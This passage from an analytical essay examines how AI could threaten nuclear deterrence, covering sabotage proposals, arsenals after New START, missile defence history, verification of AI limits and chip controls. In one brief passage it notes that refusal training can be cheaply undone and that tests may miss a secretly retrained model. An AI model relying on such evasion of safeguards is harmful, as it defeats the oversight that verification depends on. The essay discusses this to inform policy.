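The proposal also has a timing problem. Attacking data centres remains extremely dangerous until the leader has a working shield and a way to disarm its rival, because both sides can still destroy each other's cities. Once the leader has these capabilities, it is too late to attack. The best time for sabotage is therefore early, when there is the least evidence that it is necessary.

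Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. They think agreed steps and inspections would make such a war less likely.

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, disperse and protect their AI systems, and keep up technologically. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. These plans suit a gradual transition, which is what Mazarr expects. If one side were about to become immune from retaliation, its well-protected data centres would make the other side more afraid.

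### Nuclear arsenals since New START expired

Governments can also expand their nuclear forces in response. The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual count from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

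SIPRI put China's total at about 620 warheads, up from 600 in 2025, according to Start Magazine's *Nuclear race*. That is a much smaller rise than in the preceding years, but China is also making more of its weapons ready for quick use. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports that China has loaded hundreds of missiles into its three northern silo fields and is finishing 30 more silos in its eastern mountains.

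Russia and the United States still have about 86% of the world's warheads. Until February 2026, the New START treaty limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It also allowed 18 inspections a year, but these stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

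The United States and Russia reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months after New START expired, according to Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington wanted a better agreement, one including China, and that by August the two sides were not discussing one.

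Both countries could add warheads quickly because they keep spares in storage. To comply with New START, the US Navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each ballistic-missile submarine. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million to bring these tubes back into use. If each missile carried eight warheads, a submarine's load would rise from 160 warheads to 192. But adding warheads to each submarine would not make the force much harder to disarm, because an attacker that sank a submarine would destroy all the warheads on it.

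Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) cites an NBC report that the Pentagon is working on a strategy that puts more emphasis on short-range nuclear weapons. France has stopped publishing the size of its arsenal.

### Do missile defences or AI explain the build-ups?

Satellite images revealed China's new silo fields in 2021, more than three years before President Trump ordered Golden Dome, so the shield can't have started the expansion. The current AI race is also an unlikely cause, because researchers discovered the fields before ChatGPT was released.

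Older American missile defences may explain part of China's nuclear build-up. If four interceptors were fired at each warhead, the 44 in Alaska and California could engage only 11 warheads, so China's earlier arsenal of about 200 could easily have overwhelmed them. But if an American first strike destroyed 95% of that arsenal, only ten warheads would survive, and the interceptors could engage them all. The same strike would leave 31 of today's 620 warheads, of which 20 would face no interceptor. These figures overstate China's ability to retaliate because some of its missiles can't reach the United States, but they show why even a small missile defence system might worry a country that also fears a first strike.

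China had other reasons to expand its nuclear arsenal. It has much more money than it used to, its leaders want armed forces that match the country's status, and a larger arsenal might discourage American nuclear threats in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese government has said little about why it built the silos, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

American missile defence has influenced the kinds of weapons Russia builds more than their number. Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo are meant to evade American defences, but its large arsenal dates from the Cold War. Americans who support a larger deployed force mainly point to the growth of China's arsenal.

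AI could become a stronger reason for arms build-ups. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) argues that AI can combine data from phones, drones and satellites to track targets that once survived by moving. Many launchers survived in Iran, which suggests that the paper overstates what armies can do today. But a government planning missiles that will serve for decades might still prepare for such tracking.

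### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

A leading state could try to calm its rival by sharing the technology the rival fears. President Reagan proposed this to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik in October 1986. They came close to agreeing to eliminate their nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep its missile-defence research in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused and offered to share the defences once they worked.

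Gorbachev said he couldn't take Reagan's offer to share missile defenses seriously, since the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery. Reagan may have been sincere, but he would have left office years before the United States had to keep the promise. A later president would have had strong reasons to break it, because a country that receives a missile defense system can study it and learn how to defeat it.

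The United States and the Soviet Union still reached agreements. Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to missile defence as a condition for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and in 1989 the Soviet Union dropped the same condition for a treaty on long-range ones. By then the American shield looked much less likely to be built soon. The dispute became easier to settle because missile defence technology made little progress, but AI might not stall in the same way.

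A country leading in AI could make its offer to share more believable by sharing in stages, so that its rival receives something before the leader becomes immune from retaliation. This would mean giving up part of its lead in exchange for safety.

### Why a leader might accept limits

The leader might accept limits because racing could provoke an attack. Suppose again that an equal share of the disputed good is worth 5, a 95% share is worth 9.5 and a nuclear war is worth minus 100. If the leader has a 50% chance of winning the race and otherwise keeps its equal share, racing makes sense only if the risk of nuclear war is below about 2.1%. A rival that expected to lose the race and be left with the remaining 5%, worth 0.5, would accept a risk of up to about 4.3% to keep its equal share. An attack with a 3% risk of nuclear war could therefore be rational for the rival, and a leader that expected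 such an attack would do better to accept limits.

The argument fails if the leader thinks its rival is bluffing, but other reasons don't depend on whether the leader believes the threat. A leader might fear losing control of its own AI, or decide that a shield would cost far more to build than the missiles needed to overwhelm it.

An equal limit on warheads for the United States, Russia and China is harder to agree on. A limit of 1,550 each would let China expand its arsenal, while a limit near China's present total would require deep cuts by the United States and Russia. China objects to three-way talks because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Russia wants the talks to take account of British and French weapons.

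President Trump met Presidents Xi and Putin in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the three presidents agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. That principle does not limit anyone's weapons or AI.

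### What inspectors could check

The table gives a rough idea of how well each kind of limit could be verified.

| What the agreement limits | What others could observe | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-based interceptors | Silos, radars and flight tests | Better software for existing interceptors |
| Space-based interceptors | Launches and orbits | Interceptors disguised as other satellites |
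| Undersea sensors | Large arrays and the ships that lay them | Small drones and better analysis of old data |
| Computing power | Large data centres and their electricity use | What the chips are computing |
| A model's behaviour | Its answers in tests | Later retraining, or a second model kept secret |

Limits on interceptors are the easiest to verify, and the superpowers did so from 1972 to 2002, largely with their own satellites. Such limits would also address the nuclear danger directly, since even a very capable AI can't intercept missiles without equipment. But they would not restrict software that improved submarine tracking.

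Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the arms-control "dead zone", where Volpe also places biotechnology, because AI's civilian and military uses look alike and appear throughout the economy. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's army. To check an AI model, they might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

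Instead of a general treaty, they propose an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would agree to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware or giving it a technical marker. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets. Long-range missiles similarly became easier to tell apart from space rockets after governments put missiles in underground silos but kept launching space rockets from open pads.

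Marking the software in AI-equipped weapons could make them easier to count. But a state secretly preparing a disarming strike would have no reason to mark the software it planned to use. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach each stage of AI development at nearly the same time, so they don't address a state with a large lead.

### Controls on chips and models

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the short public version of the MAIM proposal in TIME, suggests tracking chips like uranium. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 there.

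Hendrycks and Khoja also support checking where chips are. A server at a known place could send a chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. This could reveal smuggling, but not whether a chip is being used to run a chatbot or design an interceptor.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American national laboratory develop better methods, including monitoring built into the chips, and that the government hire Nvidia to help.

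Rivals would also struggle to trust Delaney's suggested safeguard, an AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others. As *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains, developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The leading country could also use the model for ordinary research and then build weapons from the results without the model's help.

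### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

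Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is close to the threshold that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. If governments had to disclose when this began, rivals would need to guess less. But the four subjects do not include missile defences or submarine tracking, and a country could keep humans in charge of its AI while using it to escape nuclear retaliation.

### Speed, cost and danger

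The next table compares the main responses available to a state that fears for its deterrent.

| Response | Time needed | Cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on an AI project | Possibly days, after long preparation | Low | Retaliation, perhaps for an attack on a harmless project |
| Decoys and dispersed launchers | Months | Fairly low | Weaker control over warheads |
| Stored warheads on existing missiles | Months to a few years | Fairly low | The rival does the same |
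| New missiles and silos | Years | Perhaps $200 million for each missile and silo | A wider arms race |
| Limits on interceptors | Probably years of negotiation | Little money, but less protection from small attacks | Secret improvements in software |
| Limits on AI | Years, with methods of inspection still undeveloped | Slower progress in civilian AI | An undetected project |

A rival would probably need years to build a shield and enough sensors to become immune from nuclear retaliation, which leaves time for decoys, dispersal and extra warheads. Unlike sabotage, these can be prepared without knowing exactly what the rival's AI can do. Only sabotage would be quick enough if the rival were going to become immune within weeks.

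Extra warheads can offset only moderate improvements in the rival's attack. If each of China's 620 warheads had a 1% chance of reaching its target, about six would do so on average. If that chance fell to 0.1%, China would need 6,200 warheads for the same result. China would do better to add weapons that the same breakthrough could not defeat, and separate ways of sending them orders.

Sabotage and negotiation are hard to combine. A government that discovered foreign hackers in its AI projects would be less willing to admit foreign inspectors, who might gather information for further sabotage. Arms build-ups can sometimes help negotiations by giving each side something to trade. The Soviet Union deployed hundreds of intermediate-range missiles from the late 1970s, NATO deployed its own from 1983, and the 1987 treaty eliminated both. But that took about a decade, and the negotiators could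 count the missiles.
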